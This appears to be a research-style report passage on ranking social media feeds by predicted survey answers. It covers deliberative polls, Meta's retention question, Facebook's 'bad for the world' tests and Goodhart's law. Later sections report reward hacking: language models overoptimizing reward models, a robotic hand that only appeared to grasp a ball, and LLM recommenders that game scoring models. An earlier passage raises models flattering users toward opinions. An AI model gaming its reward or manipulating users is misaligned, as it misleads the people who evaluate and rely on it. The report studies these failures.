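With only 3 percent of the slow judgments, the best models kept about two-thirds of their advantage over always predicting 50 percent. This looks promising for feeds, but the researchers warned that the data were a poor test. People's slow answers were too similar to their fast ones, so a model could do fairly well without capturing anything deliberation added. The data also showed little sign of stable differences between people. One of the best models ignored who was answering, which a feed can't do if it is supposed to reflect each person's considered view.

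The experiment also provides little evidence about how well a person's quick reaction predicts their own later judgment. For about 80 percent of the test answers, the researchers had removed the person's own fast answer from the training data, so the models relied mostly on other people's answers.

They recommended tasks where more work steadily improves the answer and people judge something other than a fact. They had tried one such task, asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. A platform could run a similar study by asking people to rate a video right after watching it and again after reading a fact-check and thinking about what they want from their feed. The platform would learn most from the videos whose ratings changed.

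### Language models as moderators and stand-ins

Automated moderation already makes large deliberations cheaper. In the metaverse forum, Stanford's online platform managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet participants, stepped in when people were rude and took each group through the arguments for and against the proposals. The forum had 6,300 participants in groups of about ten, so human moderation would have required more than 600 moderators. Seventy-eight percent of participants said that members of their group had taken part about equally, and 73 percent said the platform had tried to make sure the group considered opposing arguments.

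A language model that takes a more active part could also steer people. *DeliberationBench* uses the results of deliberative polls to judge how language models influence their users' views, on the premise that influence is less worrying if it resembles the effect of hearing balanced arguments. This comparison can flag a model that moves people in a different direction than deliberation does, but it could miss one that uses flattery to bring someone to the same opinion as a good argument would.

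A more radical approach is to replace the people with a language model, which can be given thousands of invented identities and shown balanced arguments under each one to see how its answers change. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) points out that a model may correctly give a 60-year-old farmer's opinions but still respond to new information quite differently from real farmers. It proposes giving real and simulated people the same briefing and comparing how much each group's opinions change.

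*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared deliberations simulated with six language models to a real one, a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. The researchers based the simulated participants on the profiles of the real ones. The discussions looked convincing because the simulated participants exchanged arguments, answered one another and often changed their positions. But the simulations did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed between surveys.

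This is strong evidence against using today's simulations to decide what a public would want from its feed, because the models had unusually good information about the participants and still failed. A feed question might be easier or harder to simulate than one about nuclear power, but a platform could find out only by also convening real people and comparing the results. Jang and colleagues suggest instead using simulated deliberation to bring out arguments and perspectives. For example, before an assembly on ranking met, a model could list objections that the briefing materials had missed, and the members could decide which ones mattered.

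### Self-selection, framing and minority interests

A lottery doesn't remove self-selection, because only people who accept the invitation take part. People who give up a weekend to discuss bullying in virtual reality may care more about it than most. Organizers can balance the group by age or education, but as with survey weighting, this corrects only for the traits they have recorded. They can also make it easier for reluctant people to take part, as Meta does by offering equipment, internet access and childcare to participants who need them. Still, a lottery is likely to produce a more typical group than Tournesol's volunteers or the people who press "see less".

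Organizers can also shape the result through the questions they ask. In the metaverse forum, participants judged 56 proposals that others had written. An advisory committee had vetted the briefing materials, the experts disagreed with one another, and most participants found the materials balanced. These safeguards protect against slanted answers, but they do less to prevent a selective choice of topics, because participants can't easily notice a question that nobody asked, even if they can judge the balance of the arguments they hear. A company could hold fair forums on AI agents for years without letting any of them discuss its value function. An assembly that could add items to its own agenda would be harder to restrict in this way.

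Collective judgments can also overlook small minorities. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population would have no members in more than a third of randomly chosen assemblies of 100 people. In a system like Tournesol's, the group's ratings would almost never change a median. For example, few people other than deaf users might want videos in sign language to be "largely recommended", and a feed that followed the majority would then show fewer of them. The usual reply is that collective judgments should set defaults and limits, while each person's own preferences decide the rest. A deaf user could then still have a feed full of videos in sign language.

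That reply works for people who want to see something others don't, but it doesn't help the boy with the stammer, who wants other people to stop seeing a video they enjoy. He needs to persuade the majority, and a rating system gives him no way to give them his reasons. An assembly can invite him, or someone like him, to speak before it votes.

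## How platforms choose which survey questions to use

Suppose an assembly hears from the boy and asks the platform to rank humiliating videos lower. The platform would probably test the change on some of its users first, as it does when a team wants to rank by a new survey question. If those users opened the app less often, the platform might weaken the change or drop it. Over time, such tests also determine which survey questions a platform retains, because a team has little reason to keep collecting answers it isn't allowed to use.

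### Launch tests and levels of objective

Companies typically use different measures at each of the four levels of objective that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish:

| Level | What the company decides | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Topline | Whether the company or a team is succeeding | Daily users, revenue, views of posts that break the rules |
| Holdback | Whether a team's changes over 6 to 12 months helped, compared with users who didn't get them | Posts viewed, daily users, quality |
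| Launch | Whether to release a change after one or two weeks of testing | Clicks, posts viewed, quality |
| Value function | Which posts to put first | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

Platforms use predicted survey answers at the bottom level, but a change that adds them reaches most users only if it passes at the launch level. Two platforms at the workshop also used satisfaction surveys to judge launches or longer-term progress.

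Platforms can measure changes in use more precisely than changes in satisfaction because they record every visit but get survey answers from very few people. Suppose a test of a new survey term in the ranking formula shows that visits fell by 0.1 percent, give or take 0.03, and that satisfaction rose by 1 percent, give or take 2. The loss is almost certainly real, while the gain could be noise. A manager who acts only on statistically significant results will reject the change, even if it did make people more satisfied.

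A two-week test can also make a long-term gain look like a loss. For a random group of users, Facebook once removed several quality terms from the ranking, including terms that ranked clickbait lower. After a month these users were viewing about 0.4 percent more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, then recovered and rose within three months. Neither change involved surveys, but a survey term that lowers clickbait would have to pass the same kind of test.

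Outsiders know little about how companies weigh these measures. In 2021 a US senator asked Facebook to list the metrics behind its News Feed team's goals. In written answers almost two years later, Meta (2023) named broad areas such as safety, engagement and objectionable content, and said that its reviews didn't depend on any single metric. Meta also said that its 2018 change to favor meaningful social interactions cut use of Facebook by 50 million hours a day, and that it considered this a success because people's experience had improved. But a company can accept less time per visit and still refuse to lose visits, and tests Facebook ran in 2020 suggest that it cared more about visits than about time per visit.

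### "Good for the world" and "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked people whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. According to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the question "is meant to support demotion models", which would find posts to rank lower and so reduce unwanted negative experiences.

Facebook found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 percent, were rated "bad for the world" more often than average and "good for the world" less often. This alarmed some employees because it suggested the feed was giving the widest audience to posts people thought harmful. But part of the pattern may come from the kinds of posts that can reach many people. A photo of someone's new baby may reach only thirty friends, and hardly anyone would call it bad for the world. To separate the two explanations, Facebook would have had to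 compare posts of the same kind, such as political posts with high and low reach.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article, describes what happened when Facebook tried to act on survey answers. It draws on an internal summary of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", where P is the predicted probability that a user would call a post bad for the world. A team trained a model to predict this and ranked posts lower when the probability was high. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. According to the summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", meaning visits to the app, a number that executives watched closely.

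The team then applied a weaker demotion to a larger set of posts. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

A rule that covers more posts can remove fewer bad ones. Suppose that of every 100 posts a person sees, people would very likely rate 5 as "bad" in the survey and might rate another 15 that way. A rule that cuts views of the first 5 by 80 percent removes 4 of them. A rule that cuts views of all 20 by 10 percent removes 2, including an average of only 0.5 from the first group. Both rules use the same survey and model, so Facebook could have described either as ranking by what people consider bad for the world.

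Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the Times that no change to the feed is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". That is consistent with the summary, which gave a drop in sessions as the reason for trying a different approach. Osborne also said that the people who talked to the newspaper had no decision-making authority, but the sequence of tests comes from a document the reporters read. The article gives no figures for how far sessions or objectionable content fell, so readers can't tell how large a benefit Facebook gave up or how many visits it kept as a result.

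In an opinion piece for The Information that week, the entrepreneur Roddy Lindsay urged Facebook to accept a short-term loss and train its ranking on such surveys. His account of the experiments comes from the Times, so it doesn't independently confirm them. He assumed the loss would be temporary, as it was for YouTube's "trashy" videos, but the published accounts don't show whether sessions would have recovered.

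A drop in sessions is also hard to interpret. People may have opened Facebook less because the feed had become dull, or because they no longer kept returning to check on an argument. The second group might be glad of the change, but a launch test counts every lost visit as a negative result.

### Choosing a question for what it correlates with

Several platforms at the workshop had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched quality measures they already used. A match gives a company evidence that its users share its judgment, and makes it easier to defend ranking some posts lower. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can also search for an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial decision. They report that former Facebook employees claimed the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other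 measures of misinformation.

Suppose a company wants to rank posts lower when its model flags them as misinformation, but expects accusations of political bias. It tries ten survey questions on a sample of users. Flagged posts score no worse than others on whether they are interesting or worth people's time, but much worse on whether they are good for the world. If the company keeps only the question about whether posts are good for the world, it can say it is following its users. The answers are sincere, and the policy may be a good one. But the company has ignored the same users' answers to the other nine questions, and would presumably have picked a different question if it had wanted to lower different posts.

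Companies also choose questions that predict retention. Multiple platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey-prediction models correlated with long-term retention. Other survey models did not, and the results depended on the question's wording, the time span and whether the platform counted visits or posts viewed. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this in 2024.

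These correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem. People who like an app tend both to rate its posts highly and to keep using it, so ratings and retention would be correlated even if ranking by the ratings brought nobody back. Experiments could show whether it does, but the effects are so small that each experiment has to be large and long, and a platform can run only a few. Checking which answers predict retention in existing data is much easier.

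### Meta's question about returning

Bakhshi and colleagues, all at Meta, designed a question called Retentive Relevance with retention in mind. It asks "How likely or unlikely are you to return to [platform] to view more posts ...", with five answers from "Very likely" to "Very unlikely". The design draws on a psychological theory that people's intentions strongly predict what they do. The researchers first tried the question on eight Americans, who talked through their answers. Participants told it apart from questions about present value with 87.5 percent accuracy, which would be seven of the eight.

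The team then collected 63,708 answers on a large video feed in December 2024 and January 2025. They compared these with answers to Meta's "worth your time" and interest questions, which they had gathered under the same conditions in the same 18 countries.

To correct for nonresponse, they used a form of inverse propensity weighting called covariate balancing. It chooses weights that make the people who answered resemble everyone they are supposed to represent in age, region, time on the platform and level of use. For instance, if 30 percent of those surveyed are under 25 but only 20 percent of those who answer are, the weights have to bring the share back to 30. In symbols, the weights should satisfy

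the sum of (Z/π − 1)X over everyone surveyed = 0

where Z is 1 for a person who answered and 0 for one who didn't, π is the estimated chance of answering, and X is a characteristic such as being under 25. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the division by π, which turns it into the condition for ordinary logistic regression. This may be only a misprint, because the researchers report that after weighting the remaining differences were below 0.1 standard deviations for every characteristic.

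Answers to the return question had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with matching interests. The researchers averaged each user's answers within a topic, then correlated the averages. (An October 2025 preprint by Bakhshi and colleagues gave the same correlations but with margins of error that didn't contain them. The published version corrects the margins.) For videos about motivation, learning or home repairs, the return question correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with matching interests (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with matching interests (0.65, compared with 0.51).

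### Which answers predict a return the next day

The researchers next tested whether each question helped predict who would use the video feed the following day. They counted a person as returning if that person watched more videos that day than the least active 5 percent of active users. Their baseline model used each person's activity over the past 28 days and on the same day, their reaction to the video, its topic, and some demographic information. They then added one survey answer at a time.

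In the table, accuracy is the share of correct predictions. The ranking score is the chance that the model gives a random person who returned a higher probability of returning than a random person who didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. "Little history" refers to users with little recorded engagement.

| Survey answer added | Accuracy, all users | Ranking score, all users | Accuracy, little history | Ranking score, little history |
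|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the return question made a statistically significant difference. With it, the model got 50 more of every 1,000 predictions right, a large gain from one tap on one video. Among users with little history, answering "Very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than a like, comment or share did.

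However, the test was about which people come back, whereas a ranking system needs to predict which posts bring them back. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully answer "Very likely" about almost any video, so their answer partly reflects their habits. The baseline model had data on most users' habits, which limits this problem, but it had much less data on people with little history, and the ranking score improved most for them. To find out whether the question also identifies good posts, Meta would need to compare several answers from the same person or randomly vary which posts people see.

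The paper also gives a single baseline for all three questions, although each came from a separate survey. If the people who got the return question were easier to predict, part of the 5-point gain would come from that.

### From the answers to the ranking

Meta needed a prediction for every video, so the researchers trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest survey-prediction models:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

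Each x is a fact about the viewer and the video, each w is a learned weight, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers counted "Likely" and "Very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" answers as negative. They left out neutral answers because including them made the model less accurate.

The model's inputs include the platform's existing predictions of engagement, along with past behavior and negative feedback, which limits what the question can add. Bakhshi and colleagues stress that the answers share little information with engagement, but a model given mostly engagement data can capture only the part of an answer that can be predicted from such data. The answers may also be less independent of engagement than the researchers suggest. The mutual information, their measure of shared information, is below 0.15 for every engagement signal,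 but if both quantities were normally distributed, a value just under 0.15 would still allow a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5.

The system adjusts a video's ranking score only when the prediction is fairly extreme:

- If p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed boost, α.
- If p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p), where β is between 0 and 1.
- Otherwise, it leaves the score alone.

About 80 percent of positive predictions were right for scores above 0.76. The target for negative predictions, at scores below 0.38, was 60 percent, so the system allows a higher error rate when it lowers a video than when it raises one.

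Meta doesn't publish α or β. Suppose they are 0.6 and 0.5, and apply the rule to Dana's three videos with their original engagement scores:

| Video | Engagement score | p | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street fight | 4.15 | 0.18 | −0.5 × 0.20 = −0.10 | 4.05 |
| Puppy | 3.50 | 0.80 | +0.60 | 4.10 |
| Documentary | 2.16 | 0.60 | 0 | 2.16 |

The puppy moves just ahead of the fight, almost entirely because of its boost. Since β is less than 1, the rule can never subtract more than 0.38 points, so on this scale lowering the fight alone couldn't have closed the gap of 0.65. The boost is all or nothing. If the puppy's prediction were 0.75 instead of 0.80, the fight would stay on top, while a prediction of 0.99 would give the puppy the same boost as 0.80.

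### The 14-day test

Meta tested the adjusted ranking for 14 days against its existing one. The results include these changes, with 95 percent margins of error:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Communication activity | +0.052 ± 0.039 |
| "Not interested" | −2.6 ± 1.3 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 ± 0.095 |
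| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |

The heading of the paper's table gives the figures as percent changes, but the caption and text give them as percentage points. If people skip 40 percent of videos, a fall of 0.188 percent leaves 39.92 percent, while a fall of 0.188 percentage points leaves 39.81 percent. Percent changes are more likely, because sessions per user is a count and can't change by percentage points. The paper also lists a fall of 0.825 in the ratio of reports to likes. A fall of that many percentage points would be possible only if people had made at least eight reports for every 1,000 likes.

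The gain in sessions is tiny for each person. Someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it one extra time in about eleven months. Across a billion such users, that would add three million visits a day. Given the margin of error, the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate.

Kuaishou and TikTok reported similarly small gains in retention (0.04 and 0.01 percent, respectively). These tests suggest that ranking by predicted survey answers can slightly increase retention, though companies have little reason to publish failures.

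The fall in complaints is better evidence that people's feeds improved. People reported videos and pressed "Not interested" less often, and these changes were much larger than the gain in sessions. But few users press these buttons. The table contains no survey results, so it doesn't show whether people found more of the videos worth their time. It lists only statistically significant changes and omits total time spent.

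### Whether coming back shows that people value a feed

Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that ranking by the return question creates a "natural alignment" between users' experience, content quality and the platform's growth. Mark Zuckerberg defended a broader version of this idea in February 2026, when he testified that he starts from the assumption that "if something is valuable, people will do it more" (California Insider, *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*). In a separate deposition covered by Fortune (2026), he said that time spent had been a major goal until sometime in 2017 and that Meta had since focused on other metrics. At the February trial, a lawyer showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. The Daily Journal reported that Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for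 whether people find the platform valuable.

Retention is a better proxy than time spent, because people often decide whether to open an app when they aren't already scrolling. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the considered self makes this decision, though the impulsive self can prolong the visit. Platforms are also more likely to keep using a survey question if ranking by its answers brings people back. Facebook weakened its first "bad for the world" ranking when sessions fell, but a ranking that increases retention can keep passing launch tests and reducing complaints for years.

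The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) sets a stricter standard. It defines long-term value by people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", and says predictions of it need support from desires people have expressed, not ambiguous behavior. The return question is forward-looking and people answer it explicitly, but it asks what they expect to do, which can differ from what they hope to do. Returning is also ambiguous. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people may come back out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

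Dana might know that she will watch more street fights and wish that she wouldn't. If she answered "Very likely" and the model learned to predict 0.80 for the fight video, that video would get the same boost as the puppy video and stay first with a score of 4.75. The question can also undervalue a useful video. Someone who has just learned how to fix a tap may have found the video completely worth their time but have no reason to watch another.

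Answers to the "worth your time" question failed to predict whether users returned the next day. That gives a company that wants retention a reason to prefer the other question, but it isn't evidence that "worth your time" measures value to users badly, because a good evening's viewing needn't make anyone come back the next day. Even a perfect measure of retention would miss large differences in value. In the earlier example from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user kept coming back whether a visit was worth 10 or 1, and stayed away only when it was worth less than 0.

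The researchers became more cautious between versions of the paper. The preprint said that such feedback helps align AI systems with "users' long-term interests and values". The published version changes this to "stated interests and values" and adds that the results "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects", although its title still refers to long-term user value. Its ethics checklist says that the paper discusses the risk of "optimizing for retention at the expense of well-being", but the discussion section does not mention well-being.

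Fourteen days is too short to show whether the extra visits would last, whether people would come to regret them, or how creators would respond once the system rewarded videos that make people plan to return. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests using outside surveys of regret to check whether a platform serves its users' long-term preferences. Meta could keep a random group on the old ranking for a year, then ask both that group and people on the new ranking how many of their visits they regretted. If people on the new ranking came back more often but regretted more of their visits, growth would not be a sign that the ranking served them better.

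## What happens when survey answers become the target

Once a platform ranks posts by the survey answers it expects them to get, anything that raises those answers spreads, including things that have little to do with what people value. Even a better question than Meta's would have this problem. It doesn't arise when a company uses a survey only to learn about its users, because nobody then gains by pushing the answers up.

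The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Goodhart's law is now better known as the simpler claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. One, regressional Goodhart, comes from selecting on a noisy measure. Among the posts with the highest predicted answers, many predictions happen to be too high, so people's real answers are less favorable than predicted.

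Extremal Goodhart happens when selecting for high scores on a measure turns up cases unlike those used to check it. Suppose people rated slow, quiet videos above fast, loud ones. A model that learned this pattern might predict the highest rating for an eight-hour recording of a log fire, even though nobody had rated anything like it.

Causal Goodhart happens when a platform acts on something that is correlated with good answers but doesn't cause them. People who see many posts from close friends may rate their feeds highly, but persuading everyone to follow more accounts won't give them more close friends. A platform can also raise the score without changing any feed, for example by moving the survey to Friday evening if people give higher ratings then.

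Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. A creator who learns that a platform rewards "inspirational" videos can add a tearful reunion to the end of a furniture advertisement. Manheim and Garrabrant compare one version of this to a story, perhaps only a legend, that people in colonial India started breeding cobras after the British offered a reward for dead ones.

### How much a weak prediction can deliver

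One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. That is enough to work out the size of the regressional effect if we assume that both sets of answers follow bell curves and that the system shows the post with the highest prediction. The middle columns give standard deviations above the average post.

| Posts to choose from | Winner's prediction | Winner's actual answer | Chance the winner is below average |
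|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 38% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.65 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.97 | 16% |

With 1,000 candidate posts, the prediction for the winning post is 3.2 standard deviations above average, but the answer people would actually give is only about 0.65 above average (0.2 × 3.2). Even so, choosing from a larger pool always gives a better post on average, so this mechanism alone never makes a feed worse.

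A well-calibrated model already allows for the shortfall. It is trained to predict the answers people actually give to posts that look this promising, so it predicts an answer 0.65 standard deviations above average for the winner. The 3.2 only measures how far that prediction stands out from the model's other predictions, which are close together. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat for this reason. Its solution is to "just use Bayes", which means discounting a measure according to how unreliable it is. Discounting doesn't improve the winning post, but a model that reported the full 3.2 would give the survey term about five times the influence it deserved in the value function.

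These sums depend on the bell curves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when very large errors are common enough, the relationship can reverse among the top scorers, so that a higher score goes with a worse result. Suppose the model scores two of the 1,000 posts 5 standard deviations above average, but people find them only average. A feed that shows only the top two posts then gains nothing from the survey model, while one that shows the top 20 includes 18 sensible choices and is about 0.44 above average. The model could still pass any ordinary calibration check, because two posts in a thousand hardly affect the averages. The more serious failures are therefore likely to come from posts unlike any in the survey data and from posts made to score well.

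### Ranking systems that exploit a model's errors

The best evidence on this comes from language models, which companies train to write answers that a reward model scores highly. Like a survey-prediction model, a reward model learns from a limited number of human judgments and estimates the rest.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this goes too far. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers, at OpenAI, had a large reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller models on its judgments and selected the answers that those smaller models rated highest. As they selected harder, the true score rose, leveled off and then fell, even though the smaller model's score was still going up. When they picked the best of n answers, the true score followed this formula:

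True score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the results from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true score would be 0.90 for the best of 10 answers, peak at 1.25 for about the best of 1,400, and fall to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. The researchers fitted the formula on pools of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully at 60,000.

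Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart can't produce a fall under the usual assumptions about noise. They have seen trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones, as one would expect if longer answers were usually better in the training data.

Picking the best post from a pool is the same operation as picking the best answer from a set of candidate answers. By this formula, a system that ranks 1,000 posts puts only moderate optimization pressure on its survey model. The system that gathers those posts searches a far larger pool, so using predicted survey answers at that stage, as Meta does, gives the model's errors more chances to affect which posts are selected.

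More survey data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for the largest gain a system can achieve:

Gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, and K is how far the system may move from its starting point (the square of d above). Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no real improvement and risks doing harm. In the experiments, where a large model again stood in for people, M ran from 600 to 300,000. By this rule, that 500-fold increase raises the ceiling by only about 40 percent. The rule fitted the results very well, but plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the general lesson. A platform that wants to give predicted answers much more influence needs many times more answers.

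In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied product recommendations, which are closer to feeds. They trained a recommender to raise another model's score for how well each product fitted a user's history. On Amazon beauty data, the number of different products ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. Accuracy at predicting people's next product barely changed, so a company watching only that figure would have missed the drop. The scoring model put 3,407 different products first when it ranked them itself, so the drop didn't come from a lack of variety in its own rankings.

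The researchers then split each score into the product's average across all users and the part specific to one user. Training on the average alone left 32 products in first place, while training on the personal part left 1,830. A survey term could narrow a feed in the same way. If nearly everyone is fairly satisfied with the puppy video, a system trained on predicted satisfaction may learn to show it to nearly everyone. But the experiment didn't use survey answers or live users.

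There is less evidence from working feeds. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a recommender on Kuaishou, calls its earlier reward model "susceptible to reward hacking" but doesn't measure the problem. The engineers switched to rewarding playing time directly, compared with how long the same person had watched other videos of similar length. This avoids errors in predicting behavior, but it brings back the older problem that people watch things they don't value.

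A live test in *DrEM* (2026) suggests that noisy predictions put posts in the wrong order. Correcting for noise on a short-video platform raised comments by 1.4 percent and follows by 1.2 percent, but video views by only 0.7 percent. This fits the paper's explanation that predictions of rare actions vary more and so flip the order of two videos more often. If so, the problem may be worse for predictions of survey answers, which are rarer than comments, follows or views.

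Li and colleagues at Kuaishou report the closest result to this rise and fall in a survey-trained feed. They found that putting more weight on their preference loss first helped and then hurt. In the platforms' published A/B tests, users' actual survey answers improved, which is reassuring about the modest weights the platforms tried, but the tests provide little evidence about larger ones.

### Creators who adapt

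Creators and publishers respond to engagement-based ranking. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) reports that Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, warned Facebook in 2018 that a change to its ranking weights was encouraging low-quality content. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 Facebook finding that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly reposted material that had already drawn high engagement.

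Nothing comparable seems to be public about survey answers, and there is reason to expect them to be harder to game, because creators can't see the answers or choose who gets the question. At Kuaishou's rates, a video with a million views would collect about 100 answers at most, so if a creator asked fans to tap "Satisfied", almost none of them would see the survey.

Creators can adapt to the survey without knowing about it, because they can see which videos spread and imitate them. If the model has learned that people value videos with calm narration, calmly narrated channels will grow and others will copy the style, including some with nothing worthwhile to say. The model would then be scoring a new kind of video using a pattern it learned from the old kind. This argument is plausible but unproven, although the engagement cases show that the incentive works.

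Ordinary tests would miss how creators adapt to a survey-based ranking, because creators keep making videos for the ranking that most people have. *Choosing the Right Weights* explains that experiments on creators are hard to run because they can interfere with tests on users and because one creator's treatment can affect others. In the paper's theoretical model, a signal's weight depends on how faithfully it reflects value, how noisy it is and how well it resists manipulation. Survey answers probably reflect value faithfully and resist manipulation well, but are noisy.

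### People who answer strategically or carelessly

People also change their behavior when they think an algorithm is learning from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. After a warm-up session, participants read one of three descriptions of how the system learned their tastes. Those told it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told it mainly used listening time. The half of participants who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from the half who didn't.

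Nearly half the participants said they did such things on real platforms. Some ignored songs or posts they liked so that they wouldn't get too many more, and some kept separate accounts for different moods. The experiment is good evidence that people adapt to what they believe about a system. It tested buttons and listening time in a music player, so applying it to surveys in a feed is an extrapolation, though a small one if the survey card says that answers will improve recommendations.

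Strategic answers aren't always worse. Someone who enjoyed a video of a street fight but gives it one star to see fewer of them is thinking about their future feed, so the answer is closer to a reflective preference. But the model treats the rating as an assessment of that video. If the platform later changes how it uses the ratings, or people's beliefs about that use change, the same one-star rating can mean something else. Coordinated campaigns are a known problem with reports and blocks, but they are much harder to organize through surveys because respondents are selected at random.

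Careless answers do less damage if they are random. Suppose 70 percent of people are satisfied with one video and 40 percent with another, and a fifth of respondents pick one of the two answers at random. Measured satisfaction becomes 66 and 42 percent, so the gap shrinks but the first video still ranks higher. A consistent habit, such as always tapping the nearest button, would push both figures in the same direction. Kuaishou added its "Uncertain" option so that people without a clear opinion wouldn't have to guess, but people can still tap "Satisfied" just to dismiss the card.

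### Judging a change by the question used to train it

Meta trained its Reels model on answers to the interest question, then counted higher ratings on that question as a sign of success. Kuaishou did the same with its satisfaction question. It is less clear whether this has misled either company.

The ratings in the A/B tests came from real people reacting to new recommendations, so they could have fallen if the model had been exploiting its own mistakes. This makes the practice less circular than it may seem. The ratings are good evidence that more people gave the survey answer the company was trying to increase.

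Such a test can't detect a fault in the question. If a feed full of close matches to Dana's interests keeps her up until two, the interest ratings will still rise in both training and the test. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup has a similar gap. It captures differences between the reward model and the recorded judgments, but not between those judgments and what people want. They mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The people watching approved, so asking them the same question again would not have revealed the failure.

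### Defenses and what they cost

The most direct defense is to judge a ranking by a question that played no part in training it. Facebook did something like this when it trained its p(dislike) model on taps of the X and checked the results with surveys. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model at Kuaishou trained on predicted behavior alone, with extra weight given to pairs of videos on which signals such as clicks and watch time conflicted. The researchers then used questionnaires to test the model and reported that it matched satisfaction better. They also added their method to EASQ, which learns from questionnaires, so the questionnaires are not an independent check on that version.

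Survey answers are scarce, and asking a separate question to check the ranking uses up answers that could have improved it. The question also gradually loses its independence if the team uses it to decide which changes to launch, because the platform is then slowly optimizing for that question too. If a team tests 100 changes that do nothing and launches those that show a statistically significant gain on the separate question, about two or three will pass by chance. A separate question about satisfaction also gives little protection against the faults of a question about interests if both measure the same momentary enjoyment.

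Delayed questions help with that, since the enjoyment has faded by then, but people also forget more and decisions take longer. A team that decides on a launch after two weeks can't use an answer that arrives after a month.

Varying the wording of a survey question makes it harder for a model to exploit the quirks of one phrase. A post that scores well only on "worth your time" will stand out when another group is asked whether they would miss it. But splitting the answers among three wordings makes each margin of error about 1.7 times as wide, and a new wording breaks comparisons with earlier years unless the platform runs the old and new versions together for a while. A company that can pick a question because it predicts retention can also drop one because the results are unfavorable, so it should fix the schedule of wordings in advance.

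Platforms can also cap the influence of the survey term, much as Meta does with its modest boost for well-matched Reels. A cap limits the damage from a badly mistaken prediction, but also the benefit from a good one. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a language model for moving too far from its starting point worked much like stopping the training early. It avoided some of the decline but did not produce a higher true score. Caps are still useful because they limit the damage even from errors that nobody has found yet.

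Collecting new survey answers after each launch addresses the extremal problem more directly, because people then rate the kinds of posts that the new ranking has moved to the top. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with language models by running four rounds of collecting new judgments, retraining the reward model and optimizing again. Over-optimization shrank with each round but never quite disappeared, and for most methods the gains were small after the third round. Pooling the judgments from every round worked far better than using only the latest ones. Perhaps a model trained only on ratings of recent posts lacks the data that led it to stop recommending earlier ones.

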